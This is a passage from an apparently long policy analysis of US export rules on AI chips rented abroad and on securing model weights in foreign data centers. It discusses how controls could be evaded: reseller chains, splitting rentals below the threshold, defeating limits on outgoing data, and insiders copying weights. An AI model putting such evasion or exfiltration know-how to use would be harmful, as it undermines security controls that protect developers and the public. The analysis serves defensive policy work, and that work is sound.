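The operator also asks how the customer intends to use the chips, how many it needs and for how long. A vague answer is a warning sign, as is a request for 2,000 chips from a firm with 20 employees and no product. A specific answer is harder to test, because only the customer knows whether a model it describes as being for customer service is also for the Chinese navy. A customer could also use the recommender exception to justify a very large order.

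Resale may be the weakest point. The operator can forbid the customer from renting the chips to others, or require it to name its own customers and screen them to the same standard, but the contract binds only the direct customer. If an operator in Johor rents to a Singapore reseller, which rents to a consultancy in Dubai, which works for a company in Shanghai, each may know only its own customer. If the reports about Alibaba are right, anyone who screened Megaspeed only as a buyer would have found a Singapore cloud company and missed the Chinese company that was using the chips.

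Finally, the operator monitors activity after the customer logs in, and can do much of this without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips each account uses, for how many hours and at what power, and which internet addresses people connect from. A large training run keeps its chips busy at a nearly constant load for weeks, while a service for the public is usually quieter when its users are asleep. The operator could use these patterns to detect a training run that the customer had described as a shopping recommender.

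A customer can hide its location by routing its connection through another country, and the engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives would not have needed to connect from China at all. Operators also have commercial reasons not to look closely at customers, who pay for confidentiality and dislike explaining their workloads.

A quota is the easiest measure to enforce. Once an operator has labeled its accounts correctly, its software can automatically cap the combined total for all accounts with a Chinese parent at 12 million TPP. The quota therefore depends on every earlier check, because a Chinese customer mislabeled as Singaporean does not count toward it.

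These procedures also depend on the operator being honest. If the accusations against Megaspeed are true, the cloud company knew who its customers were and served them anyway, and no screening form would have stopped it. Its suppliers were better placed to notice. Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until a month after investigators asked for sales records, when Megaspeed had already accumulated billions of dollars in assets. The timing suggests that the government's inquiry prompted the decision more than Nvidia's own screening did.

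The United States also cannot rely on the country where a company is registered to enforce US rules. AsiaOne notes that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes fraud and false statements under its own laws. A company that rents to Chinese customers and tells its suppliers the truth may therefore violate US rules without committing an offense in Singapore.

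### Whether the threshold is in the right place

Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of industry comments. Companies can point out that 200 current chips is a small order for a commercial data center, and that 12 million TPP is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer receive annually without a license. A single rack may exceed the threshold by 2029.

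Running at 40 percent of full speed, chips totaling the threshold of 12 million TPP would take more than ten years to complete the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule treated as frontier training. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold. If BIS wanted only to prevent Chinese companies from training the very largest models abroad, it could have set the threshold much higher and spared many operators.

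However, computing power well below that level can produce a strong model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have about the same arithmetic performance as H100s. A cluster just below the threshold could repeat that run in about five months. By this measure, the threshold is rather generous. It is easier to defend as a limit on running models than on training them, since a few hundred chips can serve a useful model to many people.

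A Chinese company could also rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unrelated operators. The operators would not know about each other's rentals, and BIS has not described a register where they could compare customers. Splitting the work this way is inefficient for training one large model because the chips must exchange data constantly, although researchers have developed methods that need much less communication. Splitting would not greatly hinder running finished models or testing many small ones. If operators had to report large rentals to BIS, even those below the threshold, officials could add them up.

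### The burden on operators

The rule has little effect on the smallest operators. A university with 500 H100s and no linked sites can't exceed the threshold of 760 H100s even if it rents all of its chips to Chinese customers. Screening will be hardest for medium-sized cloud companies with a few thousand chips, which have enough capacity to break the rule but perhaps only one or two lawyers. Microsoft and Google already employ people to investigate customers. For an operator with 136,000 chips, the number that customs records reportedly attribute to Megaspeed, the threshold would be about half a percent of the fleet.

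Some operators will probably refuse more customers than the law requires. The license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but operators' due diligence must cover any Chinese ownership. If a Singaporean startup has a 5 percent investor in Shanghai, that investment does not trigger the license requirement, but a nervous operator may find it simpler to turn the startup away than to document why. BIS could prevent some of these refusals by publishing a list of acceptable evidence and protecting operators that collect it in good faith.

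Operators also face pressure from China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17. Under a 2021 law, Chinese companies can sue businesses that carry out foreign measures Beijing considers discriminatory. A Singaporean operator that ends a contract with Alibaba to keep its American supplies could therefore be sued in a Chinese court, which is a serious worry if it has assets there.

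Bureaucracy Times criticizes BIS for not saying how it will measure the rule's success. The number of license applications would be a poor measure, because a low number could mean either that operators have dropped their Chinese customers or that they are ignoring the rule. It would be more informative to publish how much Chinese-rented computing power operators declare by the February deadline and how much of it BIS then licenses.

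### Whether it will slow Chinese developers

The effect depends largely on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, which operators have generally not had to disclose. The rule should most restrict developers that need tens of thousands of recent chips in one place. China can't yet make comparable chips in sufficient numbers, smuggling that many is difficult, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide from the companies that supply its servers and electricity. If BIS refuses most licenses for such projects, Chinese developers will probably have to train their largest models on fewer or slower chips.

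They can limit the damage by keeping rentals below the threshold, using the recommender exception, or renting in the United States, if the rule does not cover American data centers. Beijing could also let more American chips into the country. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong together have almost 800 times the computing power of the threshold, so releasing even a tenth of them would replace a great deal of rented capacity.

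Tom's Hardware warns that aggressive controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster and encourage gray markets. The push toward domestic chips was already under way when renting was legal, and the Chinese government has promoted them by holding back American chips that Washington had licensed. Gray markets are the more troubling effect for this rule. A Chinese company that could rent openly in Malaysia had little need for smugglers, and the operator it rented from could truthfully tell US officials whom it served. Now both have a reason to hide the relationship, so BIS may learn less about the rentals that continue.

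## Physical and computer security at the site

Even an operator that screens every customer can have its chips stolen by a corrupt manager, or its customers' data taken by someone with a stolen password. In Supplement No. 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to cover these risks from the time a chip leaves the factory until its owner scraps it. BIS never enforced the requirements, but they remain its most detailed public account of how a foreign data center should protect American chips.

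### From the factory to the loading dock

The operator would have had to work out a shipment security plan with the chip supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the plan to include "validated" shipping companies, measures against theft and tampering, and a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of who held the goods at each handover. The operator would also have had to inspect and count the goods on delivery. If 18 servers left Taiwan and 17 reached Johor, the record would show who last held all 18.

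The operator was responsible for tracking the chips in transit, apparently even if the supplier had hired the carrier. It had 30 days to report theft, loss or signs of tampering. That is a long time, because a stolen server can be running in another country within a week, and customs officers are most likely to stop it in the first few days. BIS did not specify who would validate the shipping companies.

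The stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong shows that shipment deserves this attention, but the published certifications in the H200 rule include no comparable plan for it.

### The building and its guards

BIS banned windows in the server core, the part of the building that holds the computers. It also required data centers to follow three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, a Defense Department construction manual for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. Data centers would not have had to follow the rest of the manual.

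To secure the building's perimeter, the operator could use either round-the-clock guard patrols or an electronic system that detects intruders, with a response within 15 minutes. Burglars can do only limited strategic damage in that time. A tray from a GB300 rack holds four chips, together worth about $114,000 at the price implied by G42's approval. Losing twenty trays would be a serious loss for the owner, but those 80 chips have less than half the computing power that an operator may rent to a Chinese company without a license.

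A manager who sends out hundreds of servers with plausible paperwork is a greater danger. Guards help against this only if they check outgoing equipment against an independent list and can refuse an order from their employer. Supplement No. 10 did not require either.

US export rules can also hinder site security, because some thermal imaging cameras need an export license. BIS's July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) made a license exception for this equipment available to the UAE government and the eight listed American companies, partly to help them build data centers. The exception does not extend to G42 or Core42, so they may still need a license for some security cameras even though they can import the chips without one.

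### Tampering, seizure and disposal

Once the chips were running, the operator had to have software and hardware that could "detect and defeat tampering". BIS did not name any products or methods. An operator could use servers that will not start with altered software, switches that record when someone opens a case, and numbered seals. These measures also help show that a server still contains the chips the supplier installed.

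BIS also required a four-part security review of each site, covering who might attack and by what means, where the site was vulnerable, how likely an attack was, and how much damage it would do. This was one of the more sensible requirements, because a data center in Finland and one in Bahrain face different dangers. However, BIS did not set a level of risk at which an operator should build somewhere else.

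Operators also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips." A company can store its encryption keys abroad, as well as keeping its administrator accounts there. It can hardly prevent police with a court order from entering, and employees who destroyed the chips first might go to prison under local law.

At the end of a chip's life, the operator had to clear it of data and dispose of it in a way that others could verify. The server's drives keep their data when the power goes off, unlike the chip's fast working memory. Shredding the hardware and recording the serial numbers would be the simplest proof of disposal, but it would destroy any resale value. BIS did not require shredding, so an operator could still have sold old chips if it had any license the sale required.

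### What FedRAMP High requires

For computer security, BIS relied mainly on two existing US government standards. One, Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalog of more than 1,000 security and privacy measures, called controls, ranging from password rules to fire protection. Each organization applies only some of them, selecting a set, called a baseline, that suits its risks.

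FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's system for approving cloud services. Its legal purpose, as FedRAMP quotes the law, is to provide a reusable way to assess services that "process unclassified information used by agencies". Its low, moderate and high baselines are based on how much harm a breach could do. The high baseline contains 410 controls from the NIST catalog.

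BIS did not require a foreign data center to obtain FedRAMP approval, which would have made little sense for a site without American government customers. The site had to meet security requirements "consistent with" FedRAMP High, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS then added nine controls by number, without explaining any of them. Four show how varied they were:

| Control | What the operator would have had to do |
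|---|---|
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the doors, gates and other physical entry points |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entry points 24 hours a day, 7 days a week |
| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center, where staff watch for attacks and respond to them |
| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of forbidden programs and block them from running |

The first requirement is probably the most useful for export control, because it tests whether a stranger in a technician's uniform can reach the servers. The second would have required guards at some entrances even if an operator had sensors on its fence, so it partly removed the choice BIS gave elsewhere between patrols and electronic detection.

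The last control, which requires a list of forbidden programs, is odd because FedRAMP High already includes a stricter one that allows only approved programs to run. An operator that complies with the stricter control doesn't need such a list. PS-7, another of the nine controls, covers the staff of outside contractors and was already in the high baseline. BIS may have wanted to stress these points, or it may have assembled the nine controls in a hurry.

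### The NSA's advice on running AI systems

Neither standard was written with AI models in mind. BIS therefore also required operators to follow "all best practices" in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet that the National Security Agency published in April 2024 with American and allied partners.

The sheet advises organizations to find out where a model came from and check its digital signature before running it, because an attacker could have altered the file. It also advises them to test the model again after every change, limit administrator rights, require more than a password to log in, and record the model's inputs and outputs so that unusual behavior sets off an alert. The sheet also covers protecting model weights, for which Supplement No. 10 had additional rules. Where the sheet refers to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's general cybersecurity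 goals, operators would also have had to carry out the actions recommended for those goals.

This is good advice for a company that runs a model on its own computers, but it is much less suitable for one that rents out bare chips, because the customer chooses the model and the operator normally cannot see the model's inputs or outputs. The agencies wrote their sheet for organizations that deploy models developed by someone else, and advised them to adapt it to their circumstances. BIS made all of the advice a condition, so a cloud company would have had to ask BIS which practices applied to it, or pass the practices on to its customers by contract.

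### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42's Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) is the best-known security system behind a negotiated approval. According to the company's announcement of its November 2025 approval, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the RTE will govern how G42 deploys the licensed chips.

G42 describes the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) as a secure computing framework with controls on physical entry and logins, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of the regulated chips from other systems. It says these controls align with "NIST SP 800-53 principles", which is a looser claim than compliance with a baseline, because an assessor can check compliance control by control.

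Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the computers are physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so an intruder who takes over a cooling pump cannot use it to reach the servers. This is a strength because building equipment often runs on old software that nobody updates. Sensors throughout the site also let G42 spot changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. The data is encrypted to the FIPS 140-2 standard, which Semafor calls "military-level", though civilian US agencies use it routinely.

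#### Who designed it and who has checked it

G42 says it developed the RTE in close coordination with the US and UAE governments and under their guidance. The RTE had other goals besides keeping the chips out of Chinese hands. The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* (2025) reports that it was developed in the UAE to keep data in the country, and Semafor attributes G42's secure systems partly to worries about US court orders under the CLOUD Act.

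Protecting customers' data can conflict with investigating misuse of the chips. G42 representatives told CSIS that Core42's software encrypts data so that a foreign government that legally compelled its disclosure could not read it. This protects Emirati patients' records, but it would make it harder for American investigators to find out what a suspicious customer had been computing. If G42 shared records of how many chips the customer used and when, investigators could still learn a good deal from them.

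Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* reports that G42 hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its defenses and look for weaknesses. This is a serious test, but the contractors worked for G42 and their findings are not public. The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft in 2024. According to G42 documents, the company had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from the NIST catalog, in addition to its standard policies and the license conditions. FedRAMP High has about four times as many controls. The researchers found the claims plausible and consistent with normal industry practice, but could not fully verify them. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation.

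The US government has also praised the RTE. After a meeting of officials on March 26, 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on the "already operational" system. According to The National (2026), both sides regard it as a "gold-standard framework", a phrase G42's spokesperson had used to Semafor five months earlier. Officials from the Commerce, Energy, Defense and Treasury Departments attended the meeting and may well have reviewed the system in detail, but a joint diplomatic statement can't substitute for test results.

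#### Location checks and usage tracking

In February 2026, G42 said it intended to add a "common operating picture", which would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. A month later, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

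G42 has not explained how it will verify the chips' locations. In one known method, a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometers away. A reply from Beijing, about 6,000 kilometers away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged this method feasible and estimated that it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

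Location checks would help against smuggling but cannot show who is using a chip. For that, G42 plans to use cryptographic methods to track how much computing its clusters perform, including what it calls "token-level" tracking. If "token" has its usual meaning, a small piece of text that a language model processes, this would measure the use of finished models well, but it is less clear how it would detect someone training a new one.

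#### What the public can check

The public knows about the RTE's security from press releases, news reports and the CSIS visit, but has no list of its controls and no audit report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for G42 Cloud Technology LLC* is based on a yes-or-no questionnaire and covers G42's general cloud business, not the RTE. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* advises customers to ask for technical evidence such as lists of administrators, service logs and records of access by outside support staff. BIS could reasonably ask for the same evidence and publish a summary without helping intruders.

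G42 may no longer have to run the RTE, because the July 2026 rule probably ended its license conditions. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) makes the same argument. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and said the change would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). He could be right if G42 keeps its controls and works more closely with American agencies. That may depend largely on how much G42 wants to keep its place on the UAE list after April 2027.

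### When the host state controls the police, power and telecoms

The American standards were written mainly to protect government information. FedRAMP currently defines a breach as catastrophic if, for example, it severely disrupts a service for more than 24 hours or exposes most of the federal customer data in it. If a manager in Malaysia sold 500 spare chips to a smuggler, the service would keep running and no customer would lose data, so the theft would not meet either test, even though export controls are meant to prevent it.

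The standards also work best where the operator has a friendly government to call on. In Virginia, guards who find an intruder call the police, and a company can challenge an official's improper order in court. Abroad, the host government may itself try to seize the chips. It usually licenses the guard companies, and its police can order guards to open the gate. A 15-minute response time does not help in that case, because the responders may be the ones taking the chips.

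FedRAMP High requires emergency power, which a large site normally gets from diesel generators. At full load, a 100-megawatt data center would burn roughly 600,000 liters of diesel a day, or about 20 tanker trucks. If the host government cuts the electricity and closes the road, the site can run only until its tanks are empty, so the government can put pressure on the operator without touching the chips.

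The high baseline also requires a backup telecommunications provider that is separate from the main one. This protects against a broken cable, but a state that controls all the providers can still disconnect the site. Encryption keeps officials from reading the traffic, but if they cut the connection, administrators in the United States could neither monitor the servers nor disable them. An operator could program its servers to stop accepting work when they lose contact with those administrators. But a hospital that relied on the site would then lose service whenever an undersea cable was accidentally cut, so few host governments would welcome this design.

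G42 is an extreme case because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The state would not need to break into G42's data centers, and preventing a seizure would require staff to disobey their own chairman. Core42's *Signature Private Cloud* also hosts secret and top-secret data for Emirati government customers in G42-owned data centers, with cleared local staff. It may be separate from the RTE, but it shows how closely the company works with the state. American administrators, or copies of the logs sent abroad as they are written, would help more here than stronger physical barriers.

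Guards and windowless rooms do not protect a data center from missiles. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war that began in February 2026. According to Just Security, Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July, by which time missiles had struck its Bahrain sites again. Destroyed chips cannot reach China, but salvaged servers would be easy to loot from a damaged site with broken fences and evacuated staff. Supplement No. 10 had no specific provision for securing chips after an attack.

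### Too much security or too little

CSIS argues that the usual commercial security measures mostly address privacy and cybercrime and may not stop a determined attack by a state such as China. It applies this criticism to American data centers as well as Emirati ones. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the security gaps in AI data centers have been relatively neglected, while their energy needs have been highly publicized. FedRAMP High is considerably stricter than an ordinary commercial standard, but it is still a baseline for unclassified data, and foreign intelligence services have broken into US government systems that followed the NIST catalog.

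The conditions also required measures that have little to do with export control. FedRAMP High includes many controls to keep a service available, among them a second site that can take over if the first one fails. That makes sense for a government payment system, but a company training a model can usually wait a few days and resume from its last saved copy. A spare cluster of thousands of chips would be very expensive and would put more controlled chips abroad. Operators might have persuaded an assessor to accept something cheaper, but BIS gave no guidance on this.

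The FedRAMP High requirement also raises a question of fairness, because BIS would have demanded more of a data center in Warsaw than of one in Dallas. An American company that trains models in Texas for private customers does not have to meet that standard. BIS could justify stricter physical security in Warsaw on the grounds that US law enforcement protects the Dallas site from burglary, but hackers can attack either site from anywhere.

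The main public evidence on cost is the G42 executive's complaint to CSIS about the burden of compliance. The executive gave no figures, and a company negotiating for easier terms has a reason to complain. The physical measures are probably affordable, because fences and guards would add very little to the cost of the chips. CSIS estimates that cost at $20 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt, or at least $2 billion for a 100-megawatt site. Documenting, testing and correcting several hundred controls is more likely to strain an operator's budget, because the work is continuous and requires specialists who are in short supply.

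Time may have been a bigger obstacle, because companies had only a year to meet the baseline security requirements. American cloud companies have often needed a year or more to obtain FedRAMP approval, even with experienced staff. Microsoft already had a FedRAMP High authorization for its cloud in the United States and could have reused many of its procedures abroad. A Malaysian operator starting from an ordinary commercial certificate would have had to find an American-accredited assessor, rewrite its procedures and perhaps rebuild part of its site within that year.

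## Protecting model weights stored abroad

Thieves can steal a model's weights by copying them, without carrying anything out of the building. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore drafted a separate export control on the weights of the most advanced models, along with conditions on where data centers could keep them and how fast data could leave. BIS never enforced the control or the conditions, and it removed the control in November 2026.

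### Why a rule about chips came to cover weights

Chip limits constrain a country much less if it steals a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Weights of one terabyte fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200s, although a service with many users would need more servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered weights the hardest part of a model to replace, because developers often publish the design and supporting code, and competitors can reverse-engineer much of the rest.

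Stolen weights are harder to recover than stolen chips. BIS warned that they could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The theft is also harder to notice than a missing server because the original file stays in place, and the owner may not find out for months.

BIS allowed American developers to store advanced model weights abroad at secure sites, and it made protecting models a condition of validated end user (VEU) status. Requiring all advanced weights to stay in the United States would have conflicted with its commercial aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, called for the world's AI to run "on American rails". BIS accepted that developers might have to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service.

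### What classification 4E091 covered

BIS created classification 4E091 for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) quotes BIS as calling the amount of computing used in training "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time.

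Sending controlled weights to any other country would have required a license. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the United States and its 18 listed allies. Companies from those 19 countries could have used a license exception to store weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, as long as the site met the security and staff vetting rules in Supplement No. 10. For example, an American developer could have stored its model in a qualifying Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, but would have needed one to give the same weights to G42, subject to the presumption of denial.

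The rule also covered models trained abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the legal text in a database of AI policy documents, includes a foreign direct product rule for weights. If a Swiss company had trained a large enough closed model in Zurich on Nvidia chips, US export rules would have covered the weights and any later fine-tuned or compressed version. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it, since many foreign developers might never learn that the rule applied to them or might ignore it.

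Inside the United States, BIS was more lenient. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen normally counts as an export to that person's country, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from the 19 countries. A Chinese engineer permanently employed at an American AI company could have worked with the weights without a license. Developers therefore didn't have to apply for licenses for much of their research staff, but they had to manage the insider risk themselves.

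#### Published weights and weaker models

BIS exempted published weights, as it generally does for published technology. Supplement No. 10 added that none of its conditions prevented a company from intentionally publishing weights, data or code. A developer could therefore have posted its best model for anyone to download, including the Chinese military, but would have needed a license to give one private copy to a hospital company in Poland. Requiring a license for another copy of weights that are already public would protect nothing, and BIS probably expected few companies to give away their most advanced product. Still, the exemption let developers decide for themselves whether to give up all control over who could obtain their weights.

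Some closed models would have been exempt too, because restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. Hogan Lovells and Gibson Dunn both describe the exemption as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one. The legal text, however, exempts a model if it was trained with fewer operations than "the number needed" to train one as capable as the best published model, judged by widely used benchmarks.

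The two versions can classify the same model differently. Suppose an efficient developer publishes a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 performs slightly worse. The closed model is exempt under the law firms' description but not under a literal reading, because its developer used four times as many operations as an equally capable model needed. Companies could have asked BIS to confirm a classification, and would have had to in a case like this.

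### Where a company could train, fine-tune and run a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (Supplement No. 10) set the terms for data centers in paragraphs 7, 8 and 15(c). Under paragraph 7, a VEU could not train a 4E091 model outside the 19 countries, even in part, without permission from BIS. It also could not rent out computing power to train such a model to a company headquartered outside those countries, wherever the chips were, so an Indian company could not have rented a VEU's cluster in Texas for that purpose.

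BIS allowed fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a language, industry or task) using up to 25 percent of the operations that went into the original model. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, that limit is 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or about ten weeks of work for 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed. Adapting a model to Malay or to hospital records would normally take much less.

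Because the limit is a percentage, it grows with the amount of computation used to train the model. The owner of a model trained with 10^27 operations could have used 2.5 × 10^26 for fine-tuning in Malaysia, two and a half times the amount that the same paragraph treated as frontier training. BIS did not say whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together. A company that did four rounds at 20 percent each would have changed the model a great deal while keeping every round within the limit.

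No such limit applied to *inference*, which means running a finished model. VEUs could sell access to models over a network, and BIS wrote that it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. The distinction makes sense for preventing theft, since customers who send questions to a model don't receive its weights, but it doesn't stop them from using the answers for harm.

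### Where the weights could be stored

Paragraph 8 let VEUs store controlled weights at any site in the 19 countries. Elsewhere, apart from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, a company from one of those 19 countries had to own or operate the site, and the site had to meet the security rules by January 15, 2026.

This would have seriously restricted local companies with National Validated End User (NVEU) status. A Malaysian NVEU could eventually have had about 320,000 H100 equivalents and passed every security audit, but it could not have stored a leading closed model at a site it both owned and ran. It would have had to use open models or bring in an American or allied company as owner or operator.

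The words "own or operate" also left a gap. If an American company owned a data center and a local firm administered its servers, the site would have qualified, even though the local administrators could access the files. BIS would at least have examined the local firm, because the firm needed its own VEU status.

### Dedicated devices and limits on output

Paragraph 15(c) contained three technical rules for the weights. First, the operator had to keep them on devices that no other organization used. Cloud companies often use software to divide one machine among several customers, and a flaw in that software can let one customer read another's data. Separate machines remove this risk but leave some capacity unused.

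Next, the operator had to review every interface through which anyone could reach the weights "directly or indirectly". For each one, it had to work out the outgoing data rate needed for the interface's legitimate purpose, monitor the flow, and block anything above that rate.

The third rule applied to interfaces fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months. Such interfaces could offer only a narrow, well-defined API (application programming interface) that accepts a few kinds of request and returns a few kinds of answer. The operator had to review the API thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

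#### Working out the six-month rate

The dividing line depends on the size of the weights:

maximum rate = size of the weights ÷ six months

Copying one terabyte of model weights out of a data center over six months (about 15.8 million seconds) would require an average rate of about 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second data center connection could transfer the same amount in about 13 minutes.

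A popular service sends far more than 63 kilobytes a second. Language models produce text in pieces called tokens, which average roughly four bytes in English. At 50 tokens a second, each user would receive 200 bytes a second, so about 320 simultaneous users would reach the limit. With 10,000, the service would send two megabytes a second, enough to carry away a terabyte in less than six days.

| Size of the weights | Rate at which they leave in six months | Users receiving text at the same time |
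|---|---|---|
| 250 gigabytes | 16 kilobytes a second | about 80 |
| 500 gigabytes | 32 kilobytes a second | about 160 |
| 1 terabyte | 63 kilobytes a second | about 320 |
| 2 terabytes | 127 kilobytes a second | about 630 |

BIS did not intend to limit services to a few hundred users. A busy service could send data as fast as it needed, but only through the narrow API. If that API can return only the model's answers, even two megabytes a second of output would contain no weights. A slow interface could be more flexible. For example, leaking a terabyte through an engineer's maintenance screen limited to five kilobytes a second would take more than six years.

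BIS did not say which file size to use in the calculation. Engineers can store a model's weights at lower precision, which makes the file much smaller and usually reduces quality only slightly. An operator should have used the size of the smallest usable copy, because a thief would choose that one. The test also applied to each interface separately. Ten interfaces at 50 kilobytes a second would each pass, but together they could send out a terabyte in 23 days, so a careful operator would also have limited the total leaving the site.

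A developer that rents whole servers usually has full control of them and can copy its own files at high speed. At a VEU's data center, it would have had to give up that freedom for controlled weights. Paragraph 8 allowed it to move a model to another approved site, but even that would have taken six months at the permitted rate unless BIS accepted a special interface for such transfers, which the supplement did not mention.

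### What the output limits would have prevented

The limits work well against an intruder who gets into the network and tries to copy the whole file. At a few kilobytes a second, the theft takes so long that the operator has many chances to notice it, and an incomplete set of weights is usually of little use. The developer might also release a better model before the thief finished. Operators do not need to know how the intruder got in for the limits to work, which is useful because they cannot foresee every flaw in their software.

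However, an administrator who can raise the output limit can also defeat it. The operator would need to require two people to approve any change, keep the control on separate equipment, and send alerts to someone outside the site. BIS required monitoring and a program against insider threats, but none of these safeguards. Output limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so the guards, searches and encryption in the general security baseline have to protect against that.

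A competitor can also imitate a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This takes far less data than the weights contain, so an output limit high enough for thousands of honest users would hardly slow an imitator. The requests can also look like normal use. Operators can look for unusual accounts in their logs, and Supplement No. 10 required them to record how customers used APIs and fine-tuning tools.

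BIS's conditions covered only companies with VEU status and sites that used the license exception. They did not apply to another copy of the weights kept in California by a developer without that status. Attackers can choose the least protected copy, so strict rules for Abu Dhabi achieve less if the developer's own offices are easier to break into.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known yardstick for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should withstand:

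| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

Supplement No. 10, to which BIS did not assign a level, seems closest to Level 3 because it combined a strong general baseline with an insider program, dedicated devices and controlled interfaces. RAND goes further in some respects, recommending that developers keep few copies of the weights, reduce the number of people with access, and encrypt the weights even while the chips are using them. BIS did not limit the number of copies or people with access, or specifically require encryption during use.

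A frontier model is a likely target for level 4 and level 5 operations, and there is little public evidence that any company could withstand them. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 security was not yet achievable and would require help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic, an American AI developer, introduced stricter protections, including limits on outgoing data much like those BIS had drafted. But it said these protections were not designed to stop state programs aimed specifically at the company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had similar doubts about ordinary commercial security at data centers. Both companies and attackers have had time to improve since these assessments.

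Supplement No. 10 would therefore probably have made theft slower and more expensive without reliably stopping a major intelligence service. This would still have been worthwhile, because such services have many targets and less capable thieves are much more common.

### What applies since November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed classification 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirms. An American developer no longer needs a license just because its model took 10^26 operations to train. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "algorithmic theft" in the new rule among the activities that advanced models could support. But the rule's new data center restrictions concern who uses the computing power, and its summary includes no standard for protecting models.

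General export rules probably still apply to some transfers of model weights. BIS treated closed weights as a form of technology, and sending technology to a company on the Entity List usually requires a license, even if the technology isn't otherwise controlled. US law also makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government. These rules restrict some transfers and punish theft, but they don't require anyone to secure servers abroad, such as those in Johor.

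To protect model weights stored abroad, BIS can write security conditions into individual chip licenses. The conditions for G42 and Humain may have covered weights, but their terms are confidential. The H200 rule restricts what Chinese cloud companies may do with weights trained on rented chips. American companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the five countries added in November 2026 are exempt from licensing, so such conditions generally don't reach them, even though they are the companies most likely to host American models there.

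Developers also have their own security policies, which can be more detailed than any regulation, and they can write the same terms into their contracts with foreign data centers. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, uses RAND's security levels to decide how much protection a model needs as its abilities grow. But a company can change a voluntary policy when it becomes expensive, and outsiders usually cannot check whether the company is following it.

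Governments can sign agreements in which the host country promises not to seize weights or force employees to copy them, and promises to investigate thefts. The US agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia include terms against diverting technology, but no published text shows whether those terms cover weights.

### Whether to bring back a control on weights

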